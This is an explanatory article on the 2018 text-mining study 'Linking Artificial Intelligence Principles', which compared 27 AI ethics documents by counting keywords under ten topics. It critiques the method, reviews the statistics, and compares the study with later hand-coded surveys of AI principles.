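# Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles: a 2018 text-mining comparison of AI ethics documents

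## The 27 documents of 2018 and how their topics were counted

A principles document is a published list of values or rules for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, governments, universities, professional societies and campaign groups issue these lists. Most are short. They consist of separate items, each with a title such as "Personal Privacy" and perhaps a sentence or two of explanation, and they usually have no legal force. In December 2018, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 of these documents by counting keywords under ten topics. Alongside the paper, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu built an online collection and search tool with the same name, LAIP for short.

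Nearly all of these documents were new. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents with ethical guidance on AI, 88% of them from after 2016, in a later survey, *Artificial Intelligence*. They connect the surge with public fears that AI would take people's jobs, help malicious users, spread bias or leave nobody accountable for its decisions. National and international bodies responded by appointing expert committees, often to draft policy documents, and companies whose business relied on AI wrote their own lists of principles. Jobin and colleagues also report that critics suspect some companies of publishing principles to avoid regulation or to make a social problem look like a technical one.

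The *Asilomar AI Principles*, one of the earliest lists in the 2018 sample, came out of a January 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The organisers explain in the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that they wanted to find out whether people in AI had a shared vision. Before the meeting, they read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and tried to reduce it to a set of principles.

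Google's list followed protests by its employees. According to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018), thousands of them signed a petition in April 2018 against Project Maven, in which the American military used Google's technology to analyse drone footage. Dozens resigned the following month. In June the company published principles that ruled out projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. Google has since dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance (*Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*). A parliamentary committee wrote a third document in the sample, the "AI Code" of the British House of Lords.

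### The authors and their question

Yi Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu worked at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng was also affiliated with the academy's university and with the Berggruen Institute China Center at Peking University. A research centre under China's Ministry of Science and Technology supported the study. The three researchers posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in December 2018, and it appeared in the proceedings of SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety held at the AAAI conference in Honolulu on 27 January 2019. The workshop had 22 papers, according to *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), a notice from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that co-organised it. The computer science bibliography dblp lists LAIP among the nine "short poster papers" in *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019). That format probably explains why the paper describes several steps of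 its method in only a sentence each.

Zeng and colleagues thought no existing list of AI principles was complete, because each emphasized some concerns and omitted others. They therefore saw little point in choosing one list for everybody to adopt. They wanted to find out which topics the lists shared and which were unique to each, and eventually to combine the lists into one framework so that they filled each other's gaps. To do this, they needed a single checklist to check every document against.

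### The sample

"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" covers only documents about the general governance of AI. These include guidelines, codes and initiatives as well as texts with "principles" in the title. It excludes technically detailed discussions, including technical standards, and traditional principles for robotics. The 2019 survey, by contrast, included the robotics principles of a British research council. The 2018 paper does not describe the search method, the languages searched or the rejected candidates.

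They sorted the 27 documents by issuer type, meaning the kind of body that published them:

- Academia, non-profits and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 13 documents: the Future of Life Institute, the engineers' association IEEE, the American policy council of the computing society ACM, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the Montreal Declaration, Stanford University, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (HAIP), The Public Voice, The Future Society, the Partnership on AI, UNI Global Union and the Information Technology Industry Council.
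- Governments, 4 documents: two from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, one from the House of Lords and one from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies.
- Industry, 10 documents: two each from Microsoft and IBM, and one each from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Sage, SAP and Sony.

Two of the documents date from 2016, thirteen from 2017 and twelve from 2018. Their standing varies considerably. The rules from the head of the Allen Institute appeared in a *New York Times* opinion piece, and one of the two Microsoft lists appeared in a *Slate* essay by the company's chief executive, while the House of Lords code comes from a long official report.

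Some of the borders between the groups are debatable. The first group includes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, and the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. OpenAI is listed under industry, although it described itself as a non-profit, according to a footnote in the paper. The reference list gives an address for HAIP, one of the documents compared, on the web domain of the authors' own institute, so the authors, or at least their employer, had a stake in that document.

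*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* counted keywords only in the passages that state each document's points directly, which in most cases were the titles of the principles, and in as much of the surrounding comment as a reader would need to understand those titles. How much comment to include was a matter of judgement, and it affects the result because each extra sentence may contain another keyword.

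### Ten topics and their keywords

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* then defines ten topics, each with a list of keywords compiled by hand. The tenth is AGI/ASI (artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks.

| Topic | Hand-picked keywords (in alphabetical order) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | beneficial, common good, dignity, education, freedom, human right, human value, human-centered, human-friendly, humanity, well-being | 11 |
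| Collaboration | collaboration, cooperation, dialogue, partnership | 4 |
| Share | equal, equity, inequality, inequity, share | 5 |
| Fairness | bias, discrimination, fairness, justice, prejudice | 5 |
| Transparency | audit, explainable, intelligible, opaque, predictable, trace, transparency | 7 |
| Privacy | control the data, data protection, explicit confirmation, informed, notice and consent, personal information, privacy | 7 |
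| Security | confidential, cyberattack, cybersecurity, hacks, security | 5 |
| Safety | control the risks, controllability, human control, safety, test, under control, validation, verification | 8 |
| Accountability | accountability, responsibility | 2 |
| AGI/ASI | AGI, super intelligence, superintelligence | 3 |

The keywords total 57. Descriptions of the study sometimes confuse topics with keywords. For example, Ravit Dotan, summarising the method in a 2022 report from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, mistook the ten topic names for the keywords. The authors picked "responsibility" by hand, but Dotan described it as a word the software added later.

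Before any expansion, the humanity list has eleven terms and the accountability list only two, so a document has more ways to score for humanity. Some terms could also have been placed under other topics. A document that condemns inequality scores under "share" rather than "fairness", whereas Jobin and colleagues group equality and equity with justice. "Human control" counts towards safety but could also fit under humanity.

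### Finding related words

A fixed list of 57 terms misses a document that uses "collaborative" if the list has only "collaboration". Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles therefore used keyword expansion, which adds words of similar meaning to each hand-picked keyword. Word vectors helped find these words. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software learns the numbers from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text.

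*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* used word2vec, a method that Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, all then at Google, introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). It has two versions. The first goes through the text word by word, averages the vectors of the neighbouring words (four before and four after worked best), and uses the average to predict the word in the middle. The second, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the middle word. In both, training gradually adjusts the numbers so that the words actually in the text become more probable predictions. As a by-product, words that occur among the same neighbours end up with similar vectors, so nobody has to enter into the program that "collaboration" and "cooperation" mean nearly the same thing.

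Zeng and colleagues used word vectors that Google had already published. According to Google's *word2vec* page, the set has a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, learned from about 100 billion words of Google News. Closeness between words in the study therefore reflects how news articles use them, not how writers on ethics do.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors u and v with n numbers each,

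cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u|, the length of u, is the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ². The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In this invented example, each word has a vector of three numbers. "Collaboration" is (2, 1, 2), "cooperate" is (1, 2, 2) and "volcano" is (2, −2, −1). Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. For "collaboration" and "cooperate", the top of the fraction is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8 and the bottom is 3×3 = 9, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For "collaboration" and "volcano", the top is 2×2 − 1×2 − 2×1 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Doubling every number in a vector would not change these similarities, because they depend only on the vectors' directions.

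Scores between real words tend to be lower, and a high score does not guarantee a synonym. Google's page gives an example in which the nearest neighbours of "france" are "spain", at 0.679, and "belgium", at 0.666. These words score highly because they appear in similar sentences, which is the only kind of similarity the vectors capture.

For this reason the authors set the cutoff for each keyword by hand instead of using a fixed score. The software ranked candidate words by their cosine similarity to the keyword. A person then read down the list to the first word whose meaning clearly departed from the keyword's, and removed that word and everything below it. The authors then added some phrases of similar meaning.

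The rule can discard relevant words, as an example on the same Google page shows. In the Google News vectors, the first eight results for "Chinese river" are names of rivers or their tributaries, starting with "Yangtze_River". The ninth is "Hongze_Lake", at 0.5941, and the tenth is "Yangtse", another spelling of Yangtze, at 0.5934. Under the rule, someone collecting river names would stop at the lake and lose "Yangtse". The cut also depends on who makes it, and the paper reports no second reader, so a different team could well arrive at somewhat different lists.

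Zeng and colleagues print two of the expanded lists. "Collaboration" gained "collaborations", "collaborative", "collaboratively", "collaborate", "collaborates" and "collaborating". "Fairness" gained "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". In these two cases, the vectors mostly added other forms of the same word. Including the opposites makes sense here, since a principle against unfair treatment is also about fairness.

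*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* compares a count using only the hand-picked keywords with one using the expanded lists, which found considerably more topics in the documents. The paper takes this as a sign that expansion made the analysis more accurate. Expansion certainly made the count more sensitive, but checking whether the extra matches were correct would have required reading the documents and comparing, which the paper does not report.

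### Counting, with one principle as an example

With the word lists complete, the software searched the extracted text of each document and recorded how often the terms of each topic appeared. From these counts the authors derived their main measure, topic coverage, which is the percentage of the ten topics that a document mentions:

topic coverage = (number of topics with at least one matching term) / 10

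A document counts as covering a topic if it uses any one of the topic's terms once, so a document that mentions "privacy" in a single subordinate clause covers the topic as fully as one that devotes half its length to it. How often a topic comes up matters only in a separate comparison between issuer types. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* also ranks the documents by their coverage of keywords instead of topics.

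One example is the fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance", which states that teams building AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". As Conn (2017) explains in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, the worry is that the first team to reach a breakthrough collects the money, prestige and market power, which gives every team a reason to hurry.

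Neither word of the title is a keyword, so the title alone would match no topic. The explanatory sentence contains "safety", which is on the hand-picked list for the safety topic. It also contains "cooperate", but the hand-picked list for collaboration has only the noun "cooperation", so the verb counts through keyword expansion. The paper does not print the expanded list for "cooperation", but the one for "collaboration" includes "collaborate". No other word in the sentence is on any list. The principle matches one of the ten topics before expansion and two after, which would be 20% coverage if it were a document on its own.

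The same exercise on all 23 Asilomar principles, with their explanatory text, shows where expansion makes a difference. Taken as whole words, the hand-picked keywords match seven topics:

- humanity, through "beneficial"
- collaboration, through "cooperation"
- accountability, through "responsibility"
- AGI/ASI, through "superintelligence"
- transparency, privacy and safety, each through its own name

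The keywords "share", "fairness" and "security" are missing because the document uses "shared", "fair" and "secure" instead. The printed expansion list includes "fair", and expansion would very likely have matched the other two because they are so similar to their keywords. Counting all three would bring the total to ten.

The match for fairness is weak, though. "Fair" occurs once in the document, in a question about how to update legal systems, and that question is only an example of research that deserves funding. The match would disappear if the extract used for the comparison left out the examples, and if it kept them, a passing remark about the law would count as coverage of fairness in AI. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" notes that words with more than one meaning cause further problems.

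### The online tool

The LAIP website let users search the collection. It stored the links between documents in RDF and OWL, two formats of the Semantic Web, which is a set of standards for publishing data that programs can combine. RDF breaks information into three-part statements, such as "Race Avoidance – mentions – collaboration", and OWL defines the categories and relations that these statements may use. A program can then start from one principle and follow a shared topic to principles in other documents.

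In 2018, users of the site could look up a keyword and find terms related to it in meaning, or start from a paragraph and find similar principles in the rest of the collection. According to the project's web page, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, they could also compare documents side by side by keyword, topic or paragraph. Unlike the count in the paper, the paragraph search let readers see how two organisations had worded their treatment of the same subject. The collection started with the 27 documents and later grew.

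## What the 2018 counts showed, and how firmly

After keyword expansion, one of the 27 documents covered all ten topics, but Zeng and colleagues do not name it in their text. It could plausibly be the Asilomar principles, because their full wording can match every topic if weak matches count.

"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" ranked the documents twice, once by how many topics they covered and once by how many keywords they matched. Eight of the top ten by keywords were also in the top ten by topics. Some agreement was inevitable, since a document cannot cover a topic without matching at least one of its keywords.

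SAP's principles came tenth by keywords but only joint fourteenth by topics. According to Zeng and colleagues, SAP wrote extensively about collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety but may have missed share, accountability and AGI/ASI. The unequal lengths of the keyword lists add to the gap. Those three make up 30% of the topics but only 10 of the 57 hand-picked keywords, or 18%, so missing them lowers a document's topic ranking much more than its keyword ranking. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (HAIP), by contrast, covered eight topics, which put them joint seventh, but they go into little detail and came sixteenth by keywords.

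These positions also show that the documents covered similar numbers of topics. If tied documents share the best available place, and SAP missed only the three topics just named, then six documents covered nine or ten topics, seven covered eight, and SAP was joint fourteenth with seven. One more match, such as the word "responsibility", would have moved SAP up to joint seventh. It would also be hard to say which documents were in the "top ten" by topics, because seven of them would be tied for seventh place.

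*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* warns that low coverage may reflect a choice of emphasis rather than a lack of concern. For example, the title of one document in the sample, *Principles for Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, limits it to two of the ten topics, so readers would not expect it to discuss superintelligence.

Zeng and colleagues also write that the documents mostly share a common vocabulary. *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, a review of AI ethics and governance technology in China, cites a keyword analysis of more than 20 lists, apparently this one, for the finding that they have privacy, confidentiality, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness in common. But Zeng and colleagues chose the ten topics themselves, so the count could show only how widely the documents shared those ten and could not identify any others. For example, the Future of Life Institute's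 Asilomar list has a one-sentence principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. That sentence contains none of the hand-picked keywords, so every document in the sample could have had such a principle without affecting the results.

### Companies, governments and academia

For each topic, the authors calculated how often the documents of each issuer type mentioned it on average. They compared only issuer types, not regions. In their text they report these differences:

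- Companies mentioned collaboration more, and security and privacy less.
- Governments mentioned security more, and accountability less.

An asterisk in the paper's chart marks each pair of groups whose difference passed a statistical test. The text describes a difference as significant only for accountability, which governments mentioned less than academia did.

Zeng and colleagues suggest reasons for the pattern among companies. Companies can benefit from collaboration but may have a less collaborative atmosphere than academia, which could be why they mention it. Perhaps they prefer not to mention privacy and security because these are sensitive issues for them. These explanations are conjecture, which Zeng and colleagues word cautiously and do not test. The same reasoning could explain the opposite result. If companies had written a great deal about privacy, one could say they did so because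 it is a sensitive issue and their customers worry about it. SAP did write about it extensively, according to the paper. Zeng and colleagues do not explain why governments said relatively little about accountability.

The statistical test was a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation inside the groups. In one common version,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

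where m is a group's average number of mentions, s² is the variance of those numbers and n is the number of documents. A value of t far from zero gives a small p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Zeng and colleagues used this threshold but do not specify which version of the test they ran.

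The government group has only four documents, so each makes up a quarter of the average. Two of them come from the same Japanese ministry, which issued them in 2017 and 2018. The second very likely resembles the first, but the formula treats them as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty. The industry group has the same problem to a lesser degree, with ten documents from eight companies. Keyword counts also tend to be skewed, with many zeros and a few high numbers, and t-tests are least reliable on small groups of such data.

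The number of possible tests is a bigger problem. Ten topics and three pairs of groups allow 30 of them. Even if the issuer types did not differ at all, each test would have a 5% chance of a significant result, so 30 tests would produce 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 such results on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

The tests are not independent, because the same documents appear in several of them, so 79% is only a rough guide. The average of 1.5 does not depend on independence. The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to account for multiple tests. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, so here p would have to be below about 0.0017. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" reports no correction, and readers cannot apply one themselves because it reports only that p was below 0.05, not its exact value.

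"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" does not mention whether its counts were adjusted for length. Suppose an academic document of 500 words mentions accountability five times and a government document of 100 words mentions it once. Both mention it once per 100 words, but the raw counts are five and one. If the extracts from the government documents were shorter on average, raw counts would make those documents seem to neglect accountability even if they gave it the same share of their text.

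Accountability had only two hand-picked keywords, so its count was also among the most sensitive to the choice of words. A government document could discuss who should pay for the damage when an AI system fails and still add nothing to the count if it didn't use "accountability", "responsibility" or a closely related word.

The results also depend on which group each document belongs to. Moving the Information Technology Industry Council and the Partnership on AI from the academic group to industry would reduce the academic group from 13 documents to 11 and increase the industry group from 10 to 12. Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles does not report whether its findings would hold after this change. The difference in accountability may be real, but the evidence for it is weak. It is safer to treat all these differences as descriptions of 27 particular documents than as facts about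 how companies and governments write. Researchers later tested such differences again by coding documents by hand.

### Words with more than one meaning

A keyword count cannot distinguish between different uses of the same word, a limitation Zeng and colleagues discuss with examples. The Asilomar principles use "race" for competition between research teams and nations, which belongs under collaboration, while the trade union federation UNI Global Union uses it in the phrase "gender, race, sexual orientation", which belongs under fairness. The Asilomar principles treat "self-improvement" as a danger, meaning AI systems that make themselves more powerful, but the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) asks its members for self-improvement.

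Neither "race" nor "self-improvement" is among the 57 hand-picked keywords, so these two ambiguities probably had little effect on the results. "Transparency", however, is both a keyword and the name of a topic. People may want transparency about a system's decisions to check that they are fair, or about its workings to keep it safe and under control. "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" found that most documents concentrate on one of these meanings or mix them up.

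"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" praises the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles for separating two kinds of transparency. Under "Failure Transparency", people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under "Judicial Transparency", a system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The paper does not discuss a third use of the word, in the Asilomar principle on research culture. That principle calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers, which is about how people treat each other, not how AI systems work. All three uses count toward the same topic.

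HAIP may be a more extreme case. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Heath (2020) summarises Danit Gal's book chapter on attitudes to AI in East Asia. Among the ideas Heath attributes to HAIP are that AI should have privacy and that humans should not show bias towards machines. "Privacy" and "bias" are both on the hand-picked list. If HAIP uses these words, it would score for privacy and fairness partly because it seeks to protect machines from people, whereas nearly everyone else who writes about AI and privacy wants to protect people from machines. Two sets of principles can therefore match on a topic but make very different demands.

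### Views found in single documents

Besides the shared topics, Zeng and colleagues describe views that they found in individual documents:

- The Montreal Declaration wants AI to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", which it defines as any being able to feel pleasure, pain or emotions.
- JSAI's guidelines require AI to follow the same guidelines as the society's human members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".
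- The engineers' association IEEE recommends that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems should not receive rights equal to human rights and should always be subordinate to human judgment and control.
- IBM expects that its "cognitive systems" will not realistically become conscious or independent agents, and therefore stresses the use of AI to "augment human intelligence".

These observations are among the most informative in the paper, and they come from reading the documents rather than counting words. Keyword counts would even have hidden some of them. The Montreal passage contains "well-being", a keyword for humanity, so a sentence about more than humans would count as one about humanity. IEEE's recommendation is about which rights machines should not have, but it would count toward the same topic because it contains "human rights".

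The four passages also differ in kind. IBM predicts what machines will become, IEEE sets a rule for how to treat them, and JSAI sets a condition that a machine would have to meet. Someone who shares IBM's prediction has little reason to set JSAI's condition. Still, the passages do not strictly contradict each other, because a "quasi-member of society" could have fewer rights than a human, and IEEE limits its refusal of rights to the foreseeable future.

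### The case for combining the lists

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* presents this variety as a further reason to combine the lists, none of which it treats as complete. Zeng (2020) still held this view in the slides for a talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, writing that the lists should not compete because together they "complete each other".

The coverage count gives this argument only limited support, because one document covered all ten topics and was therefore complete by the study's own main measure. One possible reply is that a single mention of a topic is not adequate treatment of it, and that the ten broad topics contain many smaller ones. Zeng's slides give this reply some support. By October 2020 the collection had grown to at least 76 documents, and none of them covered more than 70% of a set of "finer topics". Whether a list is complete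 thus depends on how finely one divides the subject, and with a fine enough division every list will have gaps.

A larger difficulty is that combining lists can fix omissions but not disagreements. If one document leaves out privacy, another that includes it can fill the gap. But if AI should always remain under human control according to one document, and humans and machines should live as partners according to another, anyone combining the two has to decide which principle applies when. Lists that cover the same topics may also rank them differently. An auditor's need to see the data behind a decision can conflict with the privacy of the people in those data, and a list that includes both transparency and privacy does not settle which should give way. Zeng and colleagues want to study how principles "interact and complement each other", which leaves room for such conflicts, but they propose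 no method for resolving them.

### The three recommendations

The counts in "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" support its three closing recommendations for future research and lists of principles to very different degrees. The paper calls for more attention to safety from academia and industry, long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence, and a move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" design in the principles.

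Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles states that government organisations have recognised the importance of safety but that many AI companies "have not taken this seriously". Nothing in its account of the issuer types supports this charge. The differences it reports there concern collaboration, security, privacy and accountability. Governments did mention security more, but that was a separate topic with keywords such as "cyberattack" and "confidential". The charge also conflicts with the paper's own warning that a low count may reflect emphasis rather than neglect, and SAP, a company, discussed safety extensively. Companies may well have taken safety too lightly in 2018, but showing that would require evidence of what they did, such as how they tested their products.

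The recommendation on AGI is better supported. Zeng and colleagues found that most of the documents did not cover the topic, though they do not give the number in their text, and topic coverage measures whether a topic is present or absent. The count probably missed some relevant passages, because the hand-picked keyword list for AGI/ASI contains only "AGI" and two spellings of "superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's list has five principles under the heading "Longer-term Issues", including one on catastrophic and existential risks and one on AI systems that improve themselves, but only the last of the five contains any of the keywords. A document with only the first four would have scored zero for AGI/ASI.

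Keyword expansion may not have helped much here. The word vectors came from news articles, where "AGI" can also mean adjusted gross income, a US tax term, so the words closest to it may have been more about tax than about AI. Even so, better keywords would probably not have overturned the result, because many of the documents were short lists about products and services already in use. Whether the other organisations should have written about AGI is a separate question, to which "Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" answers that planning early would let people prepare for the risks.

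Zeng soon put this advice into practice as lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, published in May 2019 and available on the website of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. They call for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. In an essay for the innovation foundation Nesta, Gal called their long-term outlook unique among global principles, which seems too generous, since the Asilomar list had a whole section on the long term two years earlier.

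The call for "harmonious" principles has the least connection to the counts. Zeng and colleagues argue that existing lists concentrate on beneficial, human-centred AI and overlook that human society is itself changing. They write that future principles should consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems". The counts can show at most that words such as "beneficial" and "human-centered" were common. Even that is uncertain if we only have the topic totals, because the humanity list also includes "education" and "freedom". No keyword stands for harmony, so the counts did not measure how many documents already took such a view. Word counts also cannot show whether AI systems should be considered living beings.

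The authors also had a stake in the result. HAIP's web address belongs to their institute, and Heath names Zeng as the project's leader. The paper credits HAIP to the "HAIP Initiative" and does not mention his role. It compares HAIP with 26 other lists, using topics and keywords that Zeng and his co-authors chose, and then recommends that the others move in HAIP's direction. Nothing suggests that they tilted the count in HAIP's favour. It came joint seventh and sixteenth, and they acknowledge that it lacks detail. But readers in 2018 would have needed to know about the authors' connection to HAIP to judge the recommendation.

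Later sources make it clearer what Zeng means by harmony. Gal reports in the Nesta essay that Zeng said the phrase "optimising symbiosis" in the Beijing principles refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together without competing. In his 2020 slides, Zeng traced the idea to Confucius and set it beside the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu. Another slide lists three ways of seeing AI: as a tool, as a partner, and as a competitor or enemy.

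The argument against purely human-centred principles also rests on a forecast. In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance argued that the human-centred vision needs refining as soon as possible, because humans will probably lose their place "at the top of the intelligence pyramid". Someone who accepts this forecast could still side with IEEE, since the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people could be just as good a reason to insist on human control while people still have it as to treat machines as partners.

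## Comparisons coded by hand, 2019 to 2021

From 2019 on, several groups of researchers compared principles documents by hand coding, which means reading each document and using written rules to record the topics it discusses. Their results are relevant to the 2018 study's claims about shared vocabulary, issuer types and AGI, although they were not trying to repeat that study.

### Shared topics with different meanings

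Jobin and colleagues searched four web pages that collect links to AI guidelines, the first 200 Google results for each of six search phrases, and the reference lists of documents they had already found. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and stopped in April 2019 with 84 documents. These include at least 20 of the 27 documents in the 2018 comparison, so any agreement between the two studies is partly agreement about the same texts.

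One researcher tagged every relevant passage with a short label, without a list of topics fixed in advance. This produced 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then drew on the ethics literature to sort the labels into categories, and arrived at eleven principles. The third column of the table gives the closest match to each principle among the ten topics in the 2018 comparison.

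| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Closest topic in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | transparency |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | fairness, part of share |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 (71%) | safety, security |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | accountability |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | privacy |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 (49%) | part of humanity |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | part of humanity |
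| Trust | 28 (33%) | none |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | none |
| Dignity | 13 (15%) | part of humanity |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | none |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but five appear in more than half. This is better evidence for a shared vocabulary than the 2018 count, because the categories came largely from the documents. A third of the documents discuss trust, which was missing from Zeng and colleagues' fixed list of topics in 2018. The 2018 topics of collaboration and AGI are not separate principles in the 2019 survey, where cooperation between disciplines and interest groups appears as a means of preventing harm.

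Jobin and colleagues found that the documents nonetheless differ on what each principle means, why it matters, whom or what it applies to, and how to put it into practice. For example, different documents assign responsibility to the developer, the designer, an institution or a whole industry. Under one document, AI itself would be accountable in a human-like way, while under others, only people can be. Some recommendations also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data.

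Some of the differences are between types of issuer. To make AI more transparent, companies mostly suggested technical solutions, while data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits. Companies also wrote about discrimination much less than about fairness and bias. The 2018 keyword list could not have shown this last difference because it groups "bias", "discrimination" and "fairness" under the same topic.

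The documents came from a small part of the world. In the preprint, Jobin and colleagues count 20 from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom, 4 from Japan, and 3 each from Germany, France and Finland. They also count 19 from the European Union, 6 from its institutions and 13 from member states, but this total excludes the United Kingdom, which was still a member in April 2019. Including the British documents would raise it to 33, more than the United States. None came from China, and African and South American countries are represented only through international organisations. The limit of five search languages probably explains part of this pattern.

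At Harvard, Jessica Fjeld had the same question about vocabulary. In early 2018 she was collecting sets of AI principles in browser tabs and printouts, she recalled in an interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), and noticed "some recurring vocabulary, but how similar was it really?" She and her colleagues answered with *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a side-by-side comparison of 36 prominent documents. They grouped the contents under eight themes:

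- privacy
- accountability
- safety and security
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- human control of technology
- professional responsibility
- promotion of human values

The first five themes correspond closely to six of the topics that Zeng and colleagues had picked by hand, which suggests that those six were sensible choices. Collaboration and AGI again have no theme of their own. Neither does sustainability. People often asked Fjeld's team why, and the team replied that it had not found enough related ideas in the documents to form a theme.

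Rudschies, Schneider and Simon argue in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* that this reply shows a weakness of any ranking by frequency. How often documents mention a principle does not measure how much it matters, and a principle can drop off the list of common ground if one type of issuer leaves it out. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon also compared the "core" principles in four reviews, including the two just described, and found only justice and fairness in all four. The reviewers agreed that the documents have a common core but disagreed on what belongs to it.

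### Company documents cover fewer topics

In the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen also examined how many issues each document covers, checking 21 guidelines against 22 issues (Hagendorff, 2019). He ticked an issue only if the guideline explicitly discussed it in at least one paragraph, except in guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. For longer documents, this is much stricter than the 2018 rule, which required only a single word.

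Guidelines from industry covered 9.1 issues on average and guidelines from science 10.5. The gap looks small, but it depends heavily on who counts as industry. Only four of the eight documents in that group come from individual companies, namely Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and IBM, and each of them covers six issues. The other four are the lists of the Information Technology Industry Council (9 issues) and the Partnership on AI (8), and two versions of a long report by the engineers' association IEEE (14 and 18). Zeng and colleagues put all three of these organisations with academia and the non-profits. If Hagendorff had done the same, his averages would have been

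industry: (6 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 6.0

science and non-profits: (84 + 9 + 8 + 14 + 18) / 12 ≈ 11.1

where 84 is the total for his eight science guidelines. The gap would have grown from 1.4 issues to 5.1. The documents also differ enormously in length. Microsoft's list has 75 words and the longer IEEE report has 108,092, so it would be odd if the report did not cover more. The journal version added a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group, which raised the science average to 10.8 and left industry at 9.1.

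The strongest test of issuer types was *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021). Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues started from 224 candidates and kept 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies had issued 54 of them, companies 26, and NGOs (in which they included universities) 32. The government group was more than thirteen times as large as in the 2018 comparison.

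The team scored each document on 25 topics. A topic got 0 if it was absent and 1 if the document mentioned it only in passing. It got 2 if it had its own section or principle, or if the document did at least two of three things: define it, explain why it matters, or recommend what to do about it. In a one-page code, a single clear sentence could meet this last test, so short documents were not at a disadvantage. Two people scored every document separately, and the first author was always one of them, which kept the standard consistent. The pairs spent more than 40 hours discussing their disagreements. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021), the team puts the documents' total length at over 4,000 pages.

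Government documents touched on 16.6 of the 25 topics on average, NGO documents on 15.5 and company documents on 12. Schiff and colleagues got much the same results when they moved a small number of organisations to other groups, so this gap, unlike Hagendorff's, does not depend on a few doubtful cases.

The average score across all 25 topics was 1.02 for both governments and NGOs and 0.76 for companies. Companies raised fewer topics but discussed them about as fully as the others did. If the topics that a document never mentions are left out, all three averages are between about 1.5 and 1.63. Company documents were also shorter, averaging 14 pages against 39 for governments and 46 for NGOs, which may explain some of the difference in the number of topics covered.

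Another possible reason is how organisations write these documents. About three quarters of the government documents had at least some outside participation, such as workshops or public comments, compared with about a quarter of the company documents. Documents with little participation tended to cover fewer topics. Schiff and colleagues treat this only as a correlation, and it could arise because companies both write without outside participation and see themselves as responsible for less.

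### The 2018 differences, topic by topic

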